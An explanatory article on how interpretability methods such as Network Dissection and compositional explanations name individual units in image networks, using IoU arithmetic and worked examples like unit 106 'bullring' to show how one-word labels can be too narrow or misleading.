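# Misleading unit labels: when a neuron's one-concept name hides a broader or different behaviour

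## How a unit gets its name

Network Dissection, a method for naming the internal parts of image-recognition networks, labels unit 106 of one such network "bullring". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried longer descriptions of the same unit and concluded that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

A neural network that classifies photographs performs thousands of small computations in successive layers. Nobody gives these computations a meaning in advance; training adjusts their numerical weights until the network gives the right answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out afterwards what the parts of the network do. They often take the parts one at a time and give each a short name, such as "bus", "airplane" or "snow". Names are useful because a person can read 512 of them in a few minutes, but could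 not read 512 grids of numbers for each of 60,000 images. But a name misleads if the part responds to something broader or narrower than the named thing, or to something else altogether, or if the network uses the part for a different purpose.

How a unit's name can mislead depends on where the name came from. Network Dissection is a good method to trace in detail because every step is explicit and later work keeps returning to it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first method to describe individual neurons automatically and still uses it as a baseline for its own method.

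### From a picture to a mask

A convolutional network passes a picture through layers of filters. Each filter is a small pattern of weights that slides across its input (the picture itself in the first layer, the previous layer's output after that) and produces one number at every position. This number, called the activation, is high where the input fits the pattern. One filter, over all its positions, counts as one unit, so each unit turns a picture into a grid of numbers called its activation map. The grid is coarse in late layers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a map of 14 by 14 values.

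*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure for naming a trained network's units without changing the network.

1. The researcher runs a large set of annotated images, the probing dataset, through the network and records the unit's activation map for each image.
2. From all these activations, at every position in every image, the method finds the level T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own T.
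3. The method enlarges each activation map to the size of the image annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points from their neighbours. It then keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit mask, and the unit "fires" on them.
4. For every concept in the annotations, the method measures how well the unit mask overlaps the pixels that carry the concept.
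5. The concept with the best overlap becomes the unit's label. If the overlap score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a "detector" of that concept.

The level T is set for the whole dataset, not for each image. A 14 by 14 map has 196 positions, so 0.5% is about one position per image on average, but a unit need not fire that evenly. Its mask can fill a third of some images and be empty in most. Activations below T do not affect the unit's name.

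The overlap score is intersection over union, or IoU. Write M(x) for the unit mask on image x and L(x) for the pixels of x that carry the concept. Then

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images. The top line is the area that mask and concept share, the bottom line the area that either covers. An IoU of 1 means that the two coincide everywhere, and 0 that they never meet. One detail matters for rarer kinds of annotation: the sums take in only those images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept, since an image that nobody annotated for materials is no evidence about "wood".

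The 2020 version of the method makes three changes: the mask keeps the strongest 1% of activations, the list of candidate concepts grows to 1,825, and a second network, trained to segment objects, parts and materials in scenes, replaces human annotation. The method can therefore work on pictures that nobody has annotated, but less accurately, since the segmentation network's mean IoU is only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. Part of the mismatch between a unit and a concept in the 2020 scores may therefore be the segmentation network's error rather than the unit's.

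### The list of possible names

A unit can only receive a name that is on the list. In the 2017 procedure the list comes from the probing dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled for the purpose and called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It merges five existing collections of annotated images, and *Net2Vec* (2018), which builds on it, puts its size at over 60,000 images. The concepts fall into six kinds:

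| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, gives the total as 1,197 concepts. The column adds up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur under more than one kind.

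Each concept corresponds to one English word or phrase. When merging the collections, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", removed 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car") and excluded any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel originally annotated "left front cat leg" counts towards "cat", "leg" and "black" if the leg is black, so all three are candidate names for any unit that fires there.

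Objects, parts, materials and colours are annotated pixel by pixel, but scenes and textures are labelled only for the whole image. A scene label such as "street" covers every pixel of every street picture, including the sky, so a unit that fires only on the road surface will overlap with just a fraction of the labelled pixels. *Net2Vec* uses 1,189 of the concepts, of which only 682 have pixel-level annotations.

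Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will not score well if it matches a human concept that Broden lacks. It will still have a best-scoring concept, and the procedure does not check whether the second-best would have been a more informative name.

### What an IoU of 0.05 can mean

The label "bullring" for unit 106 had an IoU of 0.05, which is typical. Across the layer that Mu and Andreas examined, the best single concept for a unit scored 0.059 on average. The unit that Bau and colleagues labelled "airplane" in 2020 scored 0.09. Zhou and colleagues describe bus and airplane units with an IoU above 0.25 as notably good.

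Very different units can get a score of this size. Take two invented units, each with a mask of 10,000 pixels over the whole dataset. The first is labelled "grass", and Broden has 200,000 pixels of grass. The unit fires only on grass, so the intersection is 10,000, the union is 200,000, and the IoU is 0.05. The second is labelled "saddle", a concept with only 500 pixels in the dataset. The unit fires on all of them and on 9,500 pixels unrelated to saddles. The intersection is 500, the union is 10,000, and the IoU is again 0.05.

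| Invented unit | Mask | Concept | Overlap | IoU | Share of firing on the concept | Share of the concept covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grass" | 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 5% |
| "Saddle" | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.05 | 5% | 100% |
| "Wall" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 952 | 0.05 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Somebody who reads "grass" and expects the first unit to fire at the sight of a lawn will be wrong nineteen times in twenty, counting by pixels. Somebody who sees the second unit fire and infers a saddle will be wrong just as often. The third unit, "wall", is mediocre in both respects. (The masks are equal because the 0.5% rule makes them roughly so for all units, and the example shows in passing that the size of a concept affects its score.)

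The last two columns have standard names. Precision is the share of the unit's firing that falls on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the unit fires. Dividing the IoU formula through by the overlap gives the relation between the three:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

An IoU of 0.05 means that the reciprocals of precision and recall add up to 21, but it doesn't determine either one. At the cut-off of 0.04, they add up to 26. Neither reciprocal can be less than 1, so neither can be more than 25, and just meeting the cut-off guarantees only that precision and recall are both at least 4%. Even at an IoU of 0.25, a unit might have precision and recall of 40% each, or perfect precision and a recall of 25%.

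IoU is still a reasonable way to choose between names. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 scoring rules gave a lower score when a correct label was corrupted, either by deleting half of the places where the concept occurs or by adding as many false places at random. IoU was one of only five rules whose score dropped reliably in both cases, so it penalises names that are too narrow as well as names that are too broad. However, a low score doesn't show which of the two faults a name has.

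Bau and colleagues do not derive the 0.04 cut-off. They report that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks the same. This is reasonable support for using the cut-off to compare networks by the number of distinct concepts that have a detector, which was their purpose. It does not show that the name on any one unit is accurate, which is what a reader looking up that unit needs to know. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to calling units of this kind "detectors", based on how they perform as classifiers.

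Still, there is good evidence that the labels pick up something real. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied image network, and rotated them, replacing each unit with a random mixture of all 256. A later layer can undo this rotation exactly, so no information is lost and the rotated network can classify just as well. If random mixtures matched concepts as well as single units do, Network Dissection should have found about as many concepts after the rotation as before, but it found 80% fewer. Single units therefore match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures do, even though their IoU scores are low. This result is about the layer as a whole, though, and a layer can pass the test even if many of its units are wrongly named.

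### Three claims in one word

When someone calls a unit "the bus unit", a listener is likely to assume that the unit fires when there is a bus, that it never or hardly ever fires when there is none, and that the network uses it to deal with buses.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same division for language models. They read a label first as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that the label describes. "All" is the claim about recall and "only" the claim about precision. They then treat separately the claim that the neuron is a causal link between the concept in the input and the model's answer, because a network can encode a piece of information and make no use of it. (A warning for anyone who goes to these papers: Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as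 a prediction of the neuron's activity, which swaps the two words. Their "recall" is precision in the sense used here, and the reverse.)

"Only" is also easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which Gale and colleagues call the false-alarm rate. Among inputs that lack the concept, this is the share on which the unit fires. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a bus, and that a unit fires on all 100 and on 2% of the rest. Its false-positive rate is low, at 2%, but 2% of 9,900 is 198, so only about a third of the 298 images on which it fires show a bus. Most concepts are rare in a broad collection of images, so a unit can have a very low false-positive rate and still fire mostly on other things.

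IoU combines the claims about recall and precision into one number. It doesn't test the claim about role, because it is calculated only from the unit's activations and the annotations, not from later layers or the network's output. Testing that claim requires intervening on the unit. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did this by ablation, setting the unit's output to zero and measuring which kinds of scene the network then failed to recognise. Huang and colleagues use a gentler intervention. They give a model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace one neuron's value with the value it takes on a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. A unit could have high precision and recall for its concept even if neither intervention changed the network's behaviour.

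### The human check of 2017

Bau and colleagues used IoU and also asked people whether the labels were any good. This human evaluation is the original evidence that a reader can trust the names.

The network was AlexNet, trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw fifteen images for a unit, with highlights on the regions that activated it most strongly. They voted yes or no on whether a short phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Some phrases were Network Dissection labels, and others came from an earlier study in which three people had written down what they saw in each unit's top patches. Zhou and colleagues add that the phrases appeared in random order and that the raters did not know which kind they were judging.

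The results cover only what the study calls interpretable units, meaning those for which raters had accepted the human-written description as valid.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

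The 2017 paper presents the percentages as the share of labels that raters found descriptive, while the longer account presents the same figures as average positive votes. Either way, the labels do best in the last layer, where Bau and colleagues judge them "comparable" to human descriptions, a generous description of a twenty-point gap. They attribute the forty-five-point gap in the first layer to Broden's colours and textures being too limited to describe what those units respond to.

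The average for the last layer also hides wide differences between kinds of concept. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, scene labels got 86% approval, slightly more than the human descriptions of the same units. Object labels, by far the largest group with 114 units, got 75%, against 90% for the human descriptions. Texture labels got 39%, against 96%. The texture group has only 23 units, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. Both papers show an example from the fourth layer in which people saw "windows" and the algorithm chose "chequered". Both descriptions may be true of the patches, but they would lead a reader to quite different guesses about how the network uses the unit.

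The choice of units also makes the method look better. The evaluation leaves out 62 of the 256 units in the last layer because people could not agree on a valid description of them. Network Dissection may well have labelled many of these units, but nobody voted on those labels.

A more basic limit is that the raters saw only the top fifteen images for each unit. These can show whether the unit's strongest responses fall on the concept, which is precision at the very top of the range. They cannot show how often the concept occurs without the unit firing. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a pet unit that fires only on the dogs and the cat. A rater who sees only those three pictures must approve "animal" as readily as "pet", although the unit does not fire on the other three animals. IoU distinguishes the two names,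 with a score of 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

Raters can also approve names that are too narrow. If the fifteen strongest images of a unit all happened to show bullrings, raters would approve "bullring" regardless of what else its mask covered.

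## Longer formulas and the unit labelled "bullring"

Letting the method use more than one concept can show whether a unit's name is too narrow. Mu and Andreas do this with Network Dissection. They keep the unit mask, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score, but allow a label to join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. "Cat OR dog" covers every pixel annotated as either, "water AND blue" covers only pixels annotated as both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water pixels that are not blue.

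The main test case is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained to recognise kinds of scene. The labels are for the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. The probing pictures come from ADE20K, the scene photographs in Broden, and the 1,105 concepts are scenes, objects, parts and colours.

### A search through formulas

A formula is either a single concept or a combination built from other formulas with AND, OR or NOT. A unit's label is the formula with at most a set number of concepts that has the highest IoU with the unit's mask. If the maximum is one concept, this is an ordinary Network Dissection label.

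The difficulty is the number of candidates. There are 1,105 choices for the first concept. Each further concept can be any of about 1,100 others, and it can join the formula by AND, by OR or by AND NOT, which makes some 3,300 choices per step. That gives about 12 billion formulas of three concepts and about 5 × 10³⁴ of ten (many of them equivalent, since "cat OR dog" and "dog OR cat" count twice). Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

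1. Score all the single concepts and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Join each of these ten to every other concept in each of the three ways, score the roughly 33,000 results, and keep the best ten.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length. The best-scoring formula becomes the label.

For a maximum of ten concepts this means scoring about 300,000 formulas per unit, which a computer can do.

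Unit 483 is a simple example of these steps. Among single concepts, "water" has an IoU of 0.14 with the unit's mask, "river" 0.08 and "blue" 0.006. Joining the first two gives "water OR river", with an IoU of 0.15. "NOT blue" has an IoU of only 0.004 by itself, because most pixels are not blue and the unit fires on few of them. But adding it to the water formula gives "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which raises the IoU to 0.16. The unit seems to respond more to water of other colours than to blue water, which a reader would not guess from the label "water". However, the gain is only about 0.01, smaller than a discrepancy within the paper, where a second figure gives 0.13 for the same unit and formula.

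### Unit 106

The change is much larger for unit 106. The label "bullring" alone has an IoU of 0.05, while a three-concept formula reaches 0.12 and a ten-concept formula reaches 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins eight places by OR: bullrings, pitches, three kinds of baseball ground (field, stadium and batter's box), and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton. It then excludes football fields and railings. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, give the same formula, with scores of 0.049, 0.121, 0.157 and 0.169 as its length increases.

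Mu and Andreas's summary, "sports fields", is clearly a better description than "bullring". A person who relied on the old name would expect the unit not to fire on tennis courts, and would have no reason to suspect otherwise, because the unit does fire on bullrings.

But the search returned only the eight places, and "sports fields" is a human interpretation of that list. The places also share other features, such as flat open ground of one colour, often with painted lines or a barrier around it. If the unit responded to such ground wherever it occurred, the search might well have returned the same eight places, because it can only describe a unit using the concepts it was given.

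An IoU of 0.17 is still low. If precision and recall were equal, each would be about 29%, and about 70% of the unit's strongest firing would fall outside everything the formula covers.

### How three weak names beat the best one

An invented example shows why "bullring" is chosen when the label can contain only one concept. Suppose a unit's mask has 1,000 pixels over the whole dataset, and no pixel has more than one of the three annotations.

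| Label | Pixels with the label | Overlap with the mask | IoU | Share of the firing | Share of the label covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullring | 200 | 60 | 0.053 | 6% | 30% |
| Pitch | 300 | 60 | 0.048 | 6% | 20% |
| Volleyball court | 250 | 55 | 0.046 | 5.5% | 22% |
| Bullring OR pitch | 500 | 120 | 0.087 | 12% | 24% |
| All three, joined by OR | 750 | 175 | 0.111 | 17.5% | 23% |

"Bullring" scores only slightly higher than the other single names, mainly because it is the smallest of the three concepts. It overlaps the unit's mask no more than "pitch" does, and 94% of the unit's firing is outside bullrings. If the collection had included a few more bullring photographs on which the unit did not fire, the unit would have been labelled "pitch". A single word covering all three kinds of ground would have scored 0.111 and been chosen instead.

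The same arithmetic shows when adding another concept with OR raises the IoU. Suppose a formula has overlap I and union U with the mask, so that its IoU is I/U. If a new concept adds *a* pixels inside the mask and *b* pixels outside it, the new IoU is (I + *a*)/(U + *b*), which is higher than I/U exactly when *a*/*b* is higher than I/U. At an IoU of 0.053, a new concept needs just over one pixel inside the mask for every nineteen outside, or about 5% of its area. "Pitch" has 20%, well above this threshold, so adding it raises the IoU.

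The mask takes up 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept unrelated to the unit should have about 0.5% of its area inside the mask, a tenth of the 5% needed to raise the score. A common concept will not reach 5% by luck, but a rare one might. Suppose only five pictures show some kind of scene, and the unit happens to fire on a third of one of them for an unrelated reason. Nearly 7% of the concept's area then lies inside the mask, and the concept raises the score, although only by a tiny amount.

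The rule is reversed for exclusions. Removing *c* pixels inside the mask and *d* pixels outside it changes the score to (I − *c*)/(U − *d*), because the pixels inside remain part of the union. The score rises exactly when *c*/*d* is lower than I/U, so "except football fields" is a weaker statement than it sounds. When the formula for unit 106 scores about 0.16, excluding football fields raises the score as long as less than about 14% of the removed area lies inside the mask. The unit could fire on football fields more than twenty times as readily as on an average pixel, and the formula could still exclude them.

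### The whole layer

Across all 512 units, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas stop at ten because longer formulas increase the IoU only slightly.

Longer formulas also make the labels more distinct. With one concept each, the 512 units share only about 200 names. Fifteen units are labelled "pool table", twelve "house" and eleven "corridor", and the ten most common names cover 100 units. Only 42% of the names, about 80, belong to a single unit. With three concepts, 97% of the labels belong to a single unit, and with ten, all of them do.

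The few labels that still repeat at length 3 suggest what the one-word label "pool table" had covered. Two units share "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine", and another two share "pool table OR golf course OR fairway". The first pair probably responds to something about amusement arcades and the second to smooth green surfaces. Someone who saw only the one-word labels would take these units for duplicates and might expect the network to lose little if one were removed.

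Distinct labels are weak evidence of distinct units, though, because with 12 billion possible formulas, even two units that behave almost alike will rarely get exactly the same one. The unique names at length 10 therefore don't show that every unit has its own speciality, although the repeated names at length 1 do show that the short labels are coarse.

### How much a higher score proves

The rise in IoU is weak evidence for the longer formulas because it was almost certain to happen. Mu and Andreas report that it is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but the test only rules out "no increase", which was already nearly impossible. A single concept is itself a formula, so if the search is exhaustive, the best formula of up to ten concepts can never score below the best single concept. Beam search doesn't guarantee this, but it comes very close in practice. Makinwa and colleagues found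 that three-concept formulas scored higher than single concepts for 99.8% of the ResNet-18's units and for at least 99.95% in three other networks.

Even a meaningless formula can have a high IoU. Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts are mostly words and parts of speech, each present or absent in one of the two sentences. Unit 473 received a five-concept formula with an IoU of 0.586, the highest of the four that the paper prints side by side. The formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to lack the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Nearly every pair of sentences meets this condition, and Mu and Andreas mark the unit as "unclear". The score is presumably high because the unit fires on a large part of the data. Any activation above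 zero counts as firing in this experiment, and if a unit fires on 59% of the inputs, a formula true of every input scores 0.59. This problem does not affect the image units, because the threshold limits their masks to 0.5% of the pixels.

It is unknown how far the image formulas overfit. They were scored on the same pictures the search used to select them, and a search that tries 300,000 candidates will find some that fit accidents of those pictures. One check would be to choose the formula on half of the pictures and score it on the other half. Another would be to run the search on an untrained network, or on the randomly mixed units that Bau and colleagues used to test single names. Long formulas would fit those units to some degree too, and the gain there would show how much of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 comes from the formulas' flexibility alone. Makinwa and colleagues mention checks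 that randomise a network's weights when they review earlier work, but all the networks in their own experiments are trained.

Some rough bounds are still possible. Makinwa and colleagues count 22,210 pictures in ADE20K, so a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels has the area of about 111 whole pictures. Precision is never lower than IoU, so the three-concept formula for unit 106, with an IoU of 0.12, must overlap the mask over an area equal to at least 13 whole pictures. Chance matches in one or two photographs could not produce that much overlap, which in reality is spread over parts of many more pictures. The later terms, which together add only 0.05 to the IoU, are more open to doubt.

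A quantity that the search does not optimise also gives some evidence that the extra concepts are not pure noise. Mu and Andreas measured how often the whole network classifies a picture correctly when a given unit fires, and compared this with the IoU of the unit's formula. Accuracy tends to be higher for units with better-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31 at length 10), and the correlation becomes stronger as the formulas grow, whereas pure noise should have weakened it. The correlation is modest and concerns the layer as a whole, so it cannot show that any one label is accurate.

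Even taken at face value, the formulas leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas acknowledge "considerable unexplained behavior" and suggest it may come from noisy activations, errors by the units or concepts missing from Broden. A later study of the same kind of network, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), measured precision and recall for formulas of up to three concepts, using human annotations. It looked at each unit's highest range of activations, which is somewhat broader than the top 0.5%. On average, 18% of this strong firing fell on pixels that the formula describes (precision), and the unit fired on 14% of those pixels (recall).

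### Formulas that beam search misses

Beam search can discard the beginning of a good formula before adding the rest. Until recently nobody knew how often this happened, because nobody could compute the best formula for comparison. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) presented a way to compute it in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*.

La Rosa and Gilpin's method calculates, for each unfinished formula, a ceiling on the IoU that any completion could reach. If that ceiling is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach, the search drops the unfinished formula and all its completions without scoring them. To get the ceilings, the method counts each concept's pixels inside and outside the mask, and separates pixels with one annotation from those with several. A pixel annotated only "cat" is in "cat OR dog" and "cat AND NOT dog" but not in "cat AND dog", so the effect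 on such pixels is known exactly. For pixels with several annotations, the method uses limits. For example, the overlap of "cat OR dog" with the mask cannot exceed the sum of the two concepts' separate overlaps or the size of the mask. The ceilings may be too high but are never too low, so the formula left at the end is the best one.

On Broden, with about 1,200 concepts and up to three per formula, the method had to score only 47 formulas exactly for an average ResNet-18 unit. It took about an hour and a half per unit, much the same as plain beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that working through all the formulas would take some 400 million hours.

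They found that beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of the units in the ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, a much larger network. Their beam kept five formulas at each step, while Mu and Andreas kept ten and so may have missed somewhat fewer. Among the ResNet units where beam search missed the optimum, its mean IoU is only slightly lower, at 0.073 instead of 0.077. These are 9% of the units, so the mean for the layer barely changes.

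The loss in meaning can be larger, as five ResNet-18 units from the paper show:

| Unit | Formula from beam search | IoU | Optimal formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (balcony OR control tower) OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony | 0.1001 |
| 87 | (alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall | 0.0791 | (floor AND corridor) OR alley | 0.0908 |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
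| 41 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
| 70 | (bed OR ball pit) OR pillow | 0.0610 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 |

Unit 56 suggests how the misses come about. "Table OR chair" is a poor label for it, presumably because tables and chairs appear in every kind of room and the unit doesn't fire on most of them. Adding "AND dining room" would make the formula good, but the search drops "table OR chair" before it gets that far. This fits La Rosa and Gilpin's report that the misses often involve AND and AND NOT. The optimal formula is also a real improvement for units 30 and 87. Someone who read the beam-search label of unit 30 would think of glazed rooms with a view and would not expect the unit to fire on dining tables.

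For units 41 and 70, the optimum is of little help. The IoU of "pink mountains or butcher's shops" is only 0.0004 higher than that of "butcher's shops, rubble or meat", which is too small a difference to justify preferring it. The choice between these two very different descriptions depends on a few pixels, and the IoU does not show which is closer to what the unit does. The guarantee also covers only the given concepts, connectives and maximum length. La Rosa and Gilpin themselves note that quite different formulas can have similar or even equal scores.

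In a smaller group of misses, which is directly relevant to unit 106, the two formulas contain the same concepts and have the same IoU, but the brackets differ. Beam search labels one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. No picture in the dataset has a ball pit in a dining room, so that part of the label is untested. The optimal version is "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes dining rooms only for flowers. Such cases make up 17% of the misses in the ResNet-18 and 27% in DenseNet-161.

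The formula for unit 106 has the same weakness. It is a chain, so "AND NOT football field" applies to all eight places before it, but few photographs can show a badminton court that is also a football field. The exclusion can have improved the formula's fit only through pixels that carry both kinds of annotation, most plausibly those labelled "pitch". The data support something like "pitches, other than those on football fields", along with seven other places where the exclusion made no difference. "AND NOT railing" may not describe a preference either. Since scene labels cover whole pictures, an exclusion can just trim the label down to the ground. La Rosa and Gilpin's examples include formulas that appear to do this, such as "pasture AND NOT sky" and "highway AND NOT sky", the second of which could fit a unit that responds to the road surface and not to the absence of sky.

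### Detection accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues object to using one score both to choose the labels and to judge them. They propose a second score, detection accuracy, which is calculated from all the pictures in which the label applies somewhere. It is the share of those pictures in which the unit's mask touches the labelled region. This is a form of recall, counted by picture rather than by pixel, and any overlap counts, however small.

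Judged this way, the longer formulas lose most of their advantage:

| Network | Units | IoU higher for the three-concept formula | Detection accuracy higher for the three-concept formula | Detection accuracy higher for the single concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43% | 56% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 61% | 38% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45% | 54% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 43% | 56% |

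In the ResNet-18, the average detection accuracy also tends to fall as formulas grow from one concept to ten, while the average IoU rises. Makinwa and colleagues, who proposed detection accuracy, regard it as more balanced than IoU and see the result as support for short, precise labels.

That conclusion goes too far for names like "bullring". Detection accuracy doesn't measure what else the unit fires on, so it can't show that a name is too narrow. Suppose the invented unit responds to the bullring in 8 of 10 bullring pictures, to the pitch in 12 of 20 pitch pictures and to the court in 10 of 20 volleyball pictures. "Bullring" then has a detection accuracy of 80%, higher than the 60% (30 out of 50) for the formula that joins all three, although 94% of the unit's firing is on something other than the bullring. If no picture contains two of the concepts, the score of an OR formula is the average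 of its parts' scores, weighted by their numbers of pictures, so it can't exceed the best of them. Detection accuracy is therefore biased against joining concepts by OR, much as IoU is biased in favour of it.

Detection accuracy is still useful because it can reveal the opposite fault. A low value means that the named thing often appears without the unit firing, which a reader of the label would not expect. Making a formula longer does not make a high detection accuracy easier to reach, so a long formula has more support when it scores higher than the single name on detection accuracy as well as IoU. About two in five units in the ResNet-18 have a long formula that does so.

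Makinwa and colleagues also tried the measure inside the search. When they used it to pick the winner from the beam, 438 of the 512 units ended up with a single concept, and the scores of these labels were less closely related to the network's accuracy than before. The measure worked better as a stopping rule, with the search still choosing by IoU but ending once detection accuracy stopped improving. Under this rule, 245 units kept a single concept. Makinwa and colleagues inspected these by hand and judged that the concept summed up the longer formula well for 179 units but not for the other 66. One word may therefore be enough for many units. However, Makinwa and colleagues relied on their own judgement and compared the labels only with each other, without checking them against the units' firing on new pictures.

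### Other masks and other words

All of these scores depend on people having marked every concept in every picture. In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin replace the people with a segmentation model that can outline whatever a user names. The model marks the user's list of concepts in the probing pictures, and beam search uses those marks to build formulas of up to three concepts.

They first tested whether the machine's outlines were good enough, using the 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They kept the ADE20K pictures and the human annotators' concept list, so only the outlines changed. For the highest range of activations, the formulas had a mean IoU of 0.079 with the machine's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. The machine's outlines are not necessarily more correct, since some may just be coarser and so fit masks enlarged from a coarse grid. In a survey, 100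 people rated how well the concepts in the labels matched the highlighted regions, and the average was 3.53 out of 5 for both versions.

The two versions have similar scores but often different labels, with only 56% of labels in common for the highest activations. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one version and "video player" in the other. Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to sort the mismatches by whether a more general word would cover both concepts and by how often the two occur in the same pictures. For 19% of concepts, the counterpart in the other version seldom or never appeared in the same picture. They suggest that in these cases the unit responds to a visual pattern that the list has no word for, and each version assigns a different, poorly fitting label.

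This amounts to a test of how stable the labels are. Redrawing the outlines changed almost half of them, even though the units, the pictures and the list of words stayed the same. A reader who has only one of the two versions sees a definite formula with a typical IoU and no sign that the formula might easily have been different.

An open list makes it possible to fix a label when the right concept was missing from the list. One unit in the scene network received a label about brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. Judging from the pictures, it seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, which were not on the annotators' list. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and ran the search again, the new formula included them and the IoU rose. Someone has to look at the pictures and think of the missing concept first, but a bad suggestion does little harm because the search will not use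 a concept that fits the mask worse than the existing ones.

The choice of pictures can matter even more than the choice of words. La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. No suitable human annotations were available, so they first used the annotated ADE20K scenes. The labels for the highest activations then included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are far higher than any for "bullring", and the unit labelled "pool table" presumably does fire on pool tables. But the network was trained to identify birds, and the label doesn't describe what the unit responds to in a photograph of one. When they used bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU for the highest activations was only 0.077, yet survey participants rated the relevance of these labels at 4.30 out of 5, against 1.51 for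 the ADE20K labels.

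## Ways a single name can misdescribe a unit

"Bullring" misdescribes unit 106 because it names only one of several similar places the unit responds to. Other units in the same ResNet-18 have names that are wrong in different ways, and each kind of error leads a reader to a different wrong guess about how the unit will respond to a new picture.

### One member of a family

Unit 192 has the three-concept formula "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", with an IoU of 0.06. Mu and Andreas read it as a unit for tall structures. Unit 310, with "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" and an IoU of 0.16, similarly covers bathroom fittings. Their paper doesn't give one-word labels for these two units, but its appendix gives them for forty others. In 32 of those, the one-word label is also the first term of the three-concept formula, so Network Dissection probably labels unit 192 "skyscraper" and unit 310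 "sink".

A name can be too narrow for its unit. Someone who knew unit 192 only as "skyscraper" would not expect it to fire on a lighthouse on an empty coast. This is the easiest mistake to fix, since a broader name like "tall structure" covers the whole family. Unit 7 in the appendix is another example. Labelled "vineyard", it has an IoU of 0.057. Adding orchards and corn fields to the label raises the IoU to 0.127, and allowing up to ten concepts raises it only to 0.133. Mu and Andreas's summary, "fields of plants", is a better name than "vineyard".

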